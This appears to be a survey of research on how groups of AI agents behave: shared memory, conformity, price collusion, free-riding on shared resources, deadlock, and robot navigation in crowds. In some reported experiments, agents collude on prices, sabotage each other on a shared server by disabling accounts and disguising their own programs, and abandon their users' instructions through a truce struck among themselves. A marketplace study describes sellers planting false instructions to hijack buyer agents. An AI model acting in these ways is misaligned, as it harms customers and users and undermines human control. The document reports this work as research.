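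An assistant can talk to many people without having to satisfy them all. In PeopleJoin, a 2025 benchmark by Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, an assistant works in simulated organisations of 2 to 20 people. One person makes a request, and the assistant has to gather the necessary information from the others, which is difficult because it has to find out who knows what. Yang and colleagues point out that the others in such tests mainly supply information and have no competing goals for the assistant to weigh.

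### Remembering who said what

An assistant that stays in a group for months also has to remember what each person said. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 120,000 messages from simulated workplace discussions. The correct answer can depend on who is asking. For example, "token" means a piece of text to someone who works on language models but can mean a login credential to someone who designs computer systems.

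One study compared five memory systems, which store a conversation as notes or linked facts, with methods that search the original messages. The best memory system, Hindsight, answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. BM25, an old search method that ranks messages by the words they share with the question, answered 43.2% correctly and beat the other four memory systems.

Memory systems designed for one user can lose information that matters in a group. If one person moves a product launch from May to June, the system can reasonably replace the old note. But if two people name different months, they may disagree, and the system should keep both views with the names. Groups also change their decisions after long discussions, and no system correctly answered more than 28% of the questions about such changes. In most failures, the system didn't find the message containing the answer. Once it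 had the right message, the model usually answered correctly, except when people used different words for the same thing.

These low scores don't show that groups are harder to remember than individuals. Yang, Lai and colleagues accepted a question only if a standard search system had failed to answer it, which partly explains the low scores. They also had no matching test with a single user. The comparison with BM25 may also be unfair to the memory systems, which used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to process the messages. BM25 doesn't need a language model for this step, and a newer model might preserve more of what the group said.

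An assistant that serves a group also has to use the right facts once it has found them. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) argues that benchmarks for group memory mainly test recall, so they don't show whether an assistant can use what it remembers. An assistant might correctly recall that one colleague is vegetarian, another can't spend more than $20 and a third has to leave by eight, and still recommend a restaurant that suits none of them.

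## Congestion, conformity and collusion among similar agents

A group of agents can do badly because its members are too similar. Agents built on the same model tend to act alike in similar situations. Similar agents make the same error at the same time, and the effects add up, whereas varied people make different errors that often cancel out.

Suppose that 100 programs each have to choose one of two servers, and that each server can handle 60 of them. If every program chooses at random, one server is overloaded only about 3.5% of the time. If all 100 run on a model that favours the first server on a list, that server is overloaded every time. Their similarity is enough to cause this, even though the two servers can handle 120 programs between them and no program influences another's choice.

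Although similarity hurts agents that need to spread out, it helps agents that need to match each other. On DivvyBench, agents that worked from the same description agreed almost perfectly on how to divide things up.

### Identical names and a flooded queue

Anthropic's research on swarms found several cases of similar agents making the same choices. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents wrote short fiction with no guidance on subject, and several of them, in several runs, titled their first piece "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm had to build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light,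 or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have used their messages to spread out over more projects, but they didn't, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

According to Anthropic, only the model, the scaffold and the context distinguish one agent from another, so agents that share all three act alike even when they have countless options. Anthropic didn't give people the same tasks for comparison, but it would be remarkable if 18 of 30 programmers independently invented the same name.

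Duplicate branch names are easy to fix, but the same habit does more damage when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with finite bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500.

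Similarity may not be the only cause of congestion. An agent that asks for a free slot once a minute will usually lose it to one that asks 30 times a second, so varied agents could also end up racing to ask more often. Similar agents probably start racing sooner, because none of them holds back.

Network software commonly prevents such pile-ups by making each machine wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure, so that identical machines don't all retry at once. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on rules, but expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

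### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic also tested agents in a *Bertrand game*, in which sellers offer the same product and compete on price. Suppose four sellers pay 10 for each item, charge 14, and share 100 customers equally. Each sells 25 items at a profit of 4, earning 100. A seller that lowers its price to 13.90 attracts every customer and earns 390, so the others have to follow. In the textbook version of the game, this continues until the price falls to 10.

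Anthropic's games had three to eight agents acting as sellers, all with the same wholesale price and each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

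Sellers can collude using only public prices, because a price cut gains little if the others match it at once. In the example, a seller that cuts its price to 13.90 and keeps only its usual 25 customers makes a profit of 97.50 instead of 100. People who compete repeatedly can work this out too, so the agents' similarity may only make collusion easier. Equal prices don't prove collusion, since sellers that compete fully would all charge their cost of 10. The important measure is how far prices stay above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report.

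A tester who scored only the sellers' profits would count collusion as a success, so the group outcome has to include the customers, who pay for the collusion. In another of Anthropic's games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, similarity hurt the players themselves. Each player in such a game gains by betraying the others, but all do better if nobody betrays anyone. Although the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward.

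### Facts that only one agent knows

Groups can also agree too early, based on what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks. Suppose all four members of a hiring panel know the same two good things about candidate A, and each member knows one different good thing about candidate B. B has four points in favour and A has two, but each member initially knows two points for A and only one for B. The panel will choose correctly only if its members share their separate facts and take each other's seriously.

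Anthropic gave tasks of this type to groups of four agents, who discussed choices about hiring, investment and buying property and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, a majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time in groups running on Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% of the time in groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time.

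The relative coordination cost is therefore about 0.15 for Mythos 5 and 0.64 to 0.83 for the others. A coin toss would be correct half the time, so most of the models did worse than chance. This result supports premise 3 more directly than the queue or the pricing game does, because it compares a group with one agent that has the same information. It is weaker evidence about the effect of similarity, since groups of people fail in the same way.

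Telling agents to trust lone dissenters more could simply make them more trusting, which would improve their results on hidden profiles but worsen them when a source lies. In a separate test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 continued to choose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

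### How a small majority grows

Agents that start with different opinions can become alike by watching each other. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured how strongly a majority attracts such agents.

The agents start evenly split between two meaningless options, such as "k" and "z". The software then picks one agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents and their current choices, and asks which option it supports. The agent has no memory of earlier rounds, and its prompt doesn't tell it to agree with anyone. Models are often biased toward certain names, such as "Yes" over "No", so the researchers used letters and randomly swapped them.

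Let m be the majority, the difference between the two sides divided by the size of the group. If 60 agents support one option and 40 support the other, m is 0.2. The chance that the next agent chooses the leading option is approximately

(1 + tanh(bm))/2,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and b is the *majority force*. If b is 0, the agent is as likely to choose one option as the other. If b is very large, it almost always follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which many small magnetic units tend to line up with the rest. It fitted nine of the ten models well, all except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

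With b = 1.5 and m = 0.2, tanh(0.3) is about 0.291, so the chance of choosing the leading option is 64.6%. If all 100 agents chose again at once, about 65 would pick it, and m would rise to about 0.29. Repeating this would raise m to 0.41, then 0.55, until it levelled off near 0.86, with 93 agents on one side and 7 on the other. In the experiment, only one agent chooses at a time, so the majority grows more gradually. A small majority grows only if b is greater than 1. With b = 0.8, the first step would shrink m from 0.2 to 0.16, and the majority would eventually disappear.

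Complete agreement requires a stronger force, because a few agents keep choosing the other option by chance. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that b has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.3 for 100 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, b also falls as the group grows. Together, these two effects give each model an estimated limit, beyond which complete agreement would take impractically long:

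| Model | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest group tested |

These models date from 2024, and some newer ones seem not to have the same limits. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified even small majorities perfectly at every group size tested. DeepSeek's chat model had a steady b of about 1.9. That is enough to maintain a majority in a group of any size, but by De Marzo and colleagues' formula, groups of more than about 45 agents would not reach complete agreement.

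GPT-4o's majority force declined in larger groups, but not when Itkin added the number of supporters for each option to the prompt. GPT-4o could also identify the more common option in a long list when asked to do only that. Its difficulty therefore seems to come from having to work out the majority from a list and choose an option in the same step.

The task has no right answer, so the agents lose nothing by following the majority. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports De Marzo's own caution that the agents show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. Conformity could be harmful if the options differed in quality. For example, if the first few agents chose the worse of two suppliers, the rest might follow. But agents that could compare prices would have other evidence, and this experiment doesn't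 show how much weight they would give it.

### When a group prefers what its members don't

In two later studies, the agents preferred some options to others. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. An agent's choice depended on both its tendency to follow the majority and its own bias toward one of the positions. Conformity could keep a group in a misaligned position even though each agent was aligned when acting alone.

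In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that this can happen even if no agent sees the whole group. In their game, two randomly chosen agents each name one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then sampled choices from those probabilities.

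The groups sometimes strengthened a preference their members already had, and sometimes developed one when the members had almost none. They could also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". For "her" and "his", agents running on four models started with nearly identical preferences, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

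Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a difference between a group's preference and the preferences of its members, so a group that settles on "her" hasn't necessarily done anything harmful. The result still matters for testing because a tester who tried Llama alone, or in a group of five, would have missed the reversal.

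### Buyers with the same habits

A habit shared by all buyers in a market can change what sellers compete on. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in *Magentic Marketplace* with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one. An order is worth nothing to the customer if it lacks any required item or amenity. Otherwise, the customer's benefit is the order's value minus its price.

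Buyers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. If the proposals are equally good, this doesn't harm the customer. But if every agent has the same habit, a restaurant gains more by replying a second sooner than by lowering its prices. Replying first gave a business an estimated 10- to 30-fold advantage.

If all the buyers in a market run on the same vulnerable model, a dishonest seller can capture the whole market with one false description. Some businesses put false instructions in their descriptions, telling agents to choose them or to avoid their competitors. These instructions often diverted every payment by agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller models, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

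When searches returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Bansal and colleagues suggest that long lists led some agents to contact unsuitable businesses, whose early proposals they then accepted.

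This decline is evidence about a market crowded with sellers. It doesn't show that buyers hindered each other, because they didn't compete for tables. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the agents had no chance to learn from repeated purchases. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

### A town where wages stayed flat

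In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) had 100 agents run the local economy in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 registered businesses. Agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The researchers compared two-week runs averaging 0.5 tourist arrivals per hour with runs averaging 6.

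| Measure | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

Revenue more than quadrupled but wages barely moved, so wages fell from 90% to 20% of revenue. Almost no owners raised prices when their restaurants filled up or offered more pay to attract staff. In a human town, some probably would, and their competitors would respond.

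The simulation's design partly explains this. Menu prices stayed fixed unless an owner changed them, and agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 tool calls per run. Regmi and colleagues suggest that reminding owners they could raise wages might be enough to change the outcome, but they didn't test this. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave if clearly instructed to manage a business well.

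Agents also had similar habits with money. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7% of it 13 days later. People typically spend between 20% and 50% of a windfall. One thrifty person has little effect on a town's economy, but if everyone saves, the money doesn't become income for anyone else.

Two further comparisons suggest that the underlying model matters more than what each agent remembers. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers measured; median wealth, for example, fell by 22.9%. Removing the agents' memories had no detectable effect on the economy, though the comparison used only six pairs of runs and could have missed a moderate effect.

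The town also had a milder version of the flooded queue. The software limited how many conversations could take place at once, and 97% of the Qwen agents' invitations to talk failed, mainly because of this limit. Agents received thousands of error messages explaining the problem but kept sending invitations at about the same rate.

### One agent repeating itself

Similar behaviour in a group is easy to mistake for an effect of the group. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three agents talked for up to 1,000 rounds with no assigned topic. The researchers converted the text into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured the distance between them. A distance of 0 means two passages have essentially the same meaning.

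The conversations soon stopped moving to new subjects. The average distance in meaning between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was only 0.192. People's Reddit discussions of similar length on the same topics were more varied in meaning, by 0.140 on this scale. But the agents' vocabulary kept growing, so a tester who counted different words would have concluded that the conversations were still developing.

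The narrowing may not require exchange between agents, since an agent that keeps building on its own words may be enough to produce it. To test the obvious explanation, that the agents imitated each other, the researchers ran a version with one agent, which received only its own earlier text. The meaning of its text also shifted at first, and then the shift slowed in much the same way. Reducing one model's tendency to agree with others didn't prevent the narrowing either, which is further evidence against imitation as the main cause.

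The result applies most directly to aimless conversation. Unlike agents that run code or search the web, these agents received no new information from outside.

### Whether mixed groups do better

Anthropic acknowledges the main objection to its examples, that deployed agents will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude. It expects these agents to vary more than its swarms did, but still to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

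There is little direct evidence on how much variety helps. Kong and colleagues gave agents distinct personas, some based on the biographies of real scholars, and in other runs combined models from different companies. Neither change reliably widened the range of meaning. But each condition had only three runs per model, and the agents had no task in which a different point of view could help.

Variety can also make coordination harder. In the GitHub data described earlier, pairs of changes from different coding products conflicted about twice as often as pairs from the same product, although this may be because the projects differed. Flint and colleagues tested only groups whose agents all ran on the same model. The words these groups settled on varied by model, so a mixed group might avoid one model's bias or take longer to agree.

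A mixed group also has to learn what each member is good at. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, tested this by giving an agent 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, and having it pass each to one of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent could see each peer's record so far. A sensible strategy is to try both for a while before favouring one. Agents using GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one.

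A standard formula that gives extra credit to less-tested options chose the better peer more reliably. In larger experiments with varied agents, Choi and colleagues used a similar rule to decide which peer each agent should consult, and the agents' results improved substantially. Telling agents to balance new peers against proven ones often worked less well than choosing peers at random. This suggests that variety helps only if something makes the agents use it. None of these studies repeated the queue or the pricing game with several models at once, so we don't know how much variety would reduce congestion or collusion.

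## Conflict and free-riding over shared resources

Agents that differ from one another can also ruin a shared resource, even if each makes a sensible choice for its own user. Suppose many assistants use an online service that slows down under heavy load. If one assistant sends twice as many requests, its user gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner, while everyone shares the delay. Every assistant therefore has a reason to send more, and they can all end up waiting longer than if they had all held back. Benefiting from other people's restraint or contributions without doing one's own part is called *free-riding*. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue faced a similar incentive.

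### Why free-riding pays more in a large group

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this problem with three games. The simplest is the *public goods game*. In each round, each of n players has one unit, which it either keeps or contributes. The game multiplies the contributions by k and divides the result equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. If c players contribute, each player receives

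c × k/n, plus 1 if it kept its own unit.

The researchers set k to 2. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. But a player that stops contributing saves one unit and loses only 2/n from its share of the pot, so it gains 1 − 2/n no matter what the others do in that round.

| Players | Gain to the player that stops | Loss to each other player | Combined loss to the others |
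|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.97 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.99 |

The group as a whole loses one unit in every case. But in a large group, the free-rider keeps nearly all of its unit, and any other player's loss is too small to matter much.

Repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile because players can respond to free-riding by withholding their own contributions. But this threat weakens as the group grows. One player's retaliation lowers a free-rider's payoff by 0.50 in a group of 4 and by only 0.03 in a group of 64, and it lowers every innocent player's payoff by the same amount.

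### Hundreds of strategies written as code

Willis and colleagues had each language model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program that played the game by itself, because asking a model for a decision in every round would be expensive with hundreds of players. They used three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half of the prompts asked for a *collective* strategy, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a *selfish* one, using words such as "opportunistic". This produced 9,216 programs, 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game.

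The other two games have different incentives. In the *collective risk* game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and further contributions are wasted. In the *common pool* game, players harvest a resource that regrows, and taking too much leaves less for later rounds. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

One experiment mixed collective and selfish programs from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Welfare fell as the selfish share rose, much more for some models than for others. In the public goods game, groups of Gemini's selfish programs still did well, while groups with a majority of GPT's selfish programs earned almost the lowest possible total. Large groups could still do well when every program was collective. In the common pool game, all-collective groups of Claude's and GPT's programs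 achieved high welfare at all four sizes, although Gemini's reached only about 50% of the maximum in groups of 64.

These mixtures were fixed, whereas real users can change their assistants' instructions. A second experiment therefore simulated 512 users who could copy each other. In each generation, every user's program played several games in randomly formed groups. The user then compared the program's earnings with those of one randomly chosen user, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if they had earned more. With earnings on a scale from 0 to 1, a user copied someone with equal earnings half the time, and someone who had earned a full point more only 73% of the time.

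After 2,000 generations, users in large groups had mostly become selfish. The table gives averages over 100 simulations, with welfare scaled from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
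| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, welfare equals the share of choices that were contributions. Players in groups of 64 therefore contributed only 4% of the time, even though 11% of users had collective programs. Many of those programs contribute only if enough others do, so they had stopped too. The 23% welfare in the collective risk game is no better than the roughly 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. The worst result in that game is to fall one contributor short, because many players have contributed and nobody benefits.

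Small groups probably did better because some of them contained only cooperators, who earned a lot and attracted imitators. If half of all users are cooperators, a random group of 4 has a 6% chance of containing only cooperators. For a group of 64, the chance is practically zero, so its cooperators nearly always share their gains with free-riders.

### What the simulation leaves out

The result depends partly on keeping k at 2. As the group grows, each contributor gets back less of what it gives, so the experiment changes both the incentive and the number of players. Fixing k is more realistic for a service with fixed capacity, where each user's portion shrinks as more users arrive, than for a repair to a shared software library, which helps every user in full however many there are. To isolate the effect of group size, a tester could raise k to 32 for 64 players, which would keep the gain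 from free-riding at 0.50.

The programs also couldn't communicate, recognise one another or rewrite themselves during a game. They could react to the number of cooperators, but not single out a free-rider, build a reputation or make an agreement. People protect shared resources in all these ways, and deployed agents sometimes can too. But agents from different companies that use the same service often can't identify each other, so anonymity is a fair assumption for some crowds.

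The imitation model also leaves out switching costs and brand loyalty, and it assumes that users can find out how well others are doing. Willis and colleagues present their results as an indication of risks, not a forecast. Their main conclusion held when they changed how many games each user played and how strongly users favoured success. But they ran the imitation experiment only with groups of 4 and 64, so it doesn't show at what size cooperation breaks down.

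### Five agents and a lake

In an earlier test, GovSim, agents could talk and weren't told to be selfish. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught, and discuss what to do next. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the third month's catch would empty the lake. Two similar scenarios involve a pasture and a polluted river.

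The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and most of the others exhausted it within two months. Among the more successful models, agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22%. A greedy newcomer that joined four established agents after three months lowered GPT-4o's survival rate to 33.3%.

Some of this failure came from poor reasoning by individual agents. Reminding them what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount made the resource last an average of four months longer. Models that more often chose a sustainable catch when tested alone also tended to make the resource last longer in a group, but because so many models failed almost immediately, this correlation depends largely on a few successful ones.

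GovSim's 2024 scores are out of date, and Piatti and colleagues left larger populations to future work. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) presents a newer version that keeps five agents but varies how much fish the lake can provide. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, or 35 for the group. Eight newer models each played five runs per condition. A run succeeds if the lake lasts 12 rounds and no agent runs out of fish, although the group may deliberately remove members.

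| Lake | Success without self-made laws | Success with self-made laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ample (can yield 50 units a round) | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking, with just enough fish overall | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinking, with too few fish for five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

In the first column, success fell from 52.5% in a lake with fish to spare to 5.0% in one with just enough, so contention can greatly reduce success even when the number of agents stays the same. The poorest lake is not comparable, because no pattern of fishing could sustain all five agents there.

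In the second column, agents could propose laws as short programs, vote on them and then live under them. The gain in the ample lake may be due to chance, since it isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the poorest lake, the final sustainable catch was 28 units, enough for four agents. The agents often proposed laws to remove a member but seldom passed them. Across the three lakes, they approved only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the agent to be removed.

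Starting the community with a reserve of 100 units raised success in the poorest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five agents remained in ten of the eleven successful runs. Extended reasoning before decisions also raised success to 27.5%, but every group that succeeded did so by losing members. Reporting only the success rate would hide this difference, which matters to a user whose agent was expelled.

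### Agents that act at the same moment

Agents can also block each other when there is enough for everyone and nobody gains from taking too much. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with the *dining philosophers* problem, a classic puzzle in computer science. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. An agent can take a fork, release what it holds or wait. If all five take the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat until someone releases a fork. This is called a *deadlock*. Software agents could deadlock in the same way if each locked one file while waiting for a file that another had locked.

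The table shows how often the agents deadlocked or ran out of time, in 20 to 30 episodes per condition.

| Model | All act at once | Agents take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 13.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

When the agents acted at the same time, every model failed more often than a program that chose at random, though the difference for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Agents that reason alike reach for the same side, while random choices usually don't all match. Taking turns solved the problem for three of the five models. Claude and Grok agents still failed, largely because they kept waiting until time ran out.

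With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single round of messages before each action lowered the failure rate only from 90% to 86.7%. Three rounds eliminated deadlock, probably because the agents could read each other's plans and change their own. A rule that half the agents should reach left first and the others right first worked equally well without any messages.

Doubling the number of agents at the table to ten cut Gemini's failure rate from 90% to 10%. This is partly because a deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with ten agents. But each agent also ate nearly four times as often, so the definition of failure doesn't fully explain the improvement. Both tables had the same number of forks per agent, and each agent shared forks with only two neighbours. Adding agents therefore doesn't necessarily make an environment harder if density and contention stay the same.

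### Three agents on one server

Even a few agents can conflict seriously if each can succeed only by undoing the others' work. To create such a conflict, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one server and told each to rewrite the server's Python program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). The agents didn't know about each other at first, and each had enough control over the server to shut the others out. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model tested.

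Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly stopped each other's programs and disguised their own software to protect it. Anthropic classified the endings in four ways:

- *Force*: one agent settles the conflict by shutting the others out.
- *Passivity*: all but one of the agents give up.
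- *Truce*: all three agree to a resolution.
- *Not settled*: the conflict is still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually ended within two hours, whether or not by truce. In many truces, the agents apologised in writing, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in.

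The 98% figure overstates how cooperative Mythos 5 was. Anthropic counted some episodes as truces even though one agent had locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. Scoring only the end state leaves out these attacks, which could have done lasting damage on a real server. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force sooner.

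A truce can also fail the users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. The Rust agent proposed this, expecting Rust to win, and the other two then abandoned their users' instructions. The choice of language belonged to the users, and *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that agents shouldn't be able to settle such questions among themselves. It recommends limiting agents' permissions and requiring them to stop work and consult a person when instructions conflict. A single agent given all three instructions would probably have noticed the contradiction before writing any code, but Anthropic doesn't report testing one as a control.

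The experiment can't show how often such conflicts happen in deployment, because Anthropic planted the contradiction, gave the agents unusually broad powers and tested only its own models, though it says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design. The experiment does show that a test for this kind of failure doesn't need many agents, because the agents were so strongly coupled through the shared server that three were enough to cause a conflict.

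## Robots and driverless cars in dense surroundings

Density is hard to define for software agents, which may share a calendar, a server or a budget. For robots and cars it is a physical quantity, and engineers have measured its effects on traffic for decades. Robotics also offers some of the clearest tests of premise 3, because researchers can add people to a room while keeping the robot and its task the same.

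### How flow depends on density

For pedestrians, density (k) is the number of people per square metre. Flow (q) is the number of people who pass each second for every metre of a corridor's width. If people walk at an average speed of v metres per second, then

q = k × v.

People slow down as space fills, so a rise in density increases k but reduces v. Duives, Sparnaaij and colleagues (2019), in *How Many People Can Simultaneously Move Through a Pedestrian Space?*, list several formulas that researchers have fitted to real crowds. The one for subway passengers is q = 1.46k − 0.35k², which gives these values:

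| People per square metre | Speed (metres per second) | Flow (people per metre per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Flow peaks at about 2.1 people per square metre, half the density at which the formula predicts a standstill. Beyond the peak, adding people reduces the number who get through each minute. This is worse than in the queue described earlier, where an overloaded server still finishes jobs at its full rate.

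The curve also means that flow alone can't show how crowded a place is. A flow of 1.11 occurs both at 1 person per square metre, when people walk comfortably, and at about 3.2, when they shuffle at 0.35 metres per second.

*Enhanced empirical data for the fundamental diagram and the flow through bottlenecks*, a 2008 review of earlier measurements, reports peaks at densities from 1.75 to 7 people per square metre. Flow depends partly on the direction of movement. Duives and colleagues sent 130 to 140 volunteers through narrow corridors and found a lower maximum flow when two streams crossed at right angles than when they met head-on.

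Researchers also disagree about whether people can keep moving at extreme densities. *Pedestrian Flow Analysis in High-Density Crowds* (2024) collects experiments in which people stopped moving, but Duives and colleagues cite two studies of pilgrims in Mecca who kept moving at more than 9 people per square metre.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot in a crowd can fail by hitting someone or by not moving at all. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied the second failure, known as the *freezing robot problem*. It develops in four steps:

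1. The robot predicts each pedestrian's path separately, as if nobody would react to the robot.
2. Each prediction becomes less certain further into the future, so the area that the person might occupy grows.
3. The robot rejects any path that is too likely to cross one of these areas.
4. In a dense enough crowd, the areas block every path, and the robot stops or makes an unnecessary detour.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that even perfect prediction of where everyone will walk isn't enough. The robot looks for the path with the lowest cost, which combines the path's length with penalties for collisions. If other people's paths are fixed, each additional person can only block routes, so the lowest cost either stays the same or rises. For example, the robot treats a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder as a moving wall, although they would probably let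 someone through.

Trautman's solution is to predict the paths of the robot and the pedestrians together. The model starts with the probability of each individual path. It then multiplies these by a factor for every pair, at every moment, that depends on the distance d between them:

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²).

Here h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two people are in the same place, 0.40 when they are a distance h apart, and 0.99 at three times that distance. This makes collisions very unlikely, and the most probable combination of paths may be one in which the group parts and the robot goes through.

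The robot takes the next step of its own path in that combination, observes what people do, and recalculates. If someone doesn't make room, the new observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation and the robot goes around them. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that everyone will give way, because it would make the robot dangerously aggressive.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this approach in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. In 488 runs, a robot tried to cross six metres of floor at densities up to about one person per square metre. They counted a run as unsafe if the operator had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid a collision.

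The robot that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of its runs, compared with 19% for the best cooperative version. However, a larger share of the cooperative version's runs took place in sparse crowds. With the same mix of densities, the first robot's unsafe rate would be about twice the cooperative version's, instead of more than three times. Above 0.8 people per square metre, neither version was reliably safe.

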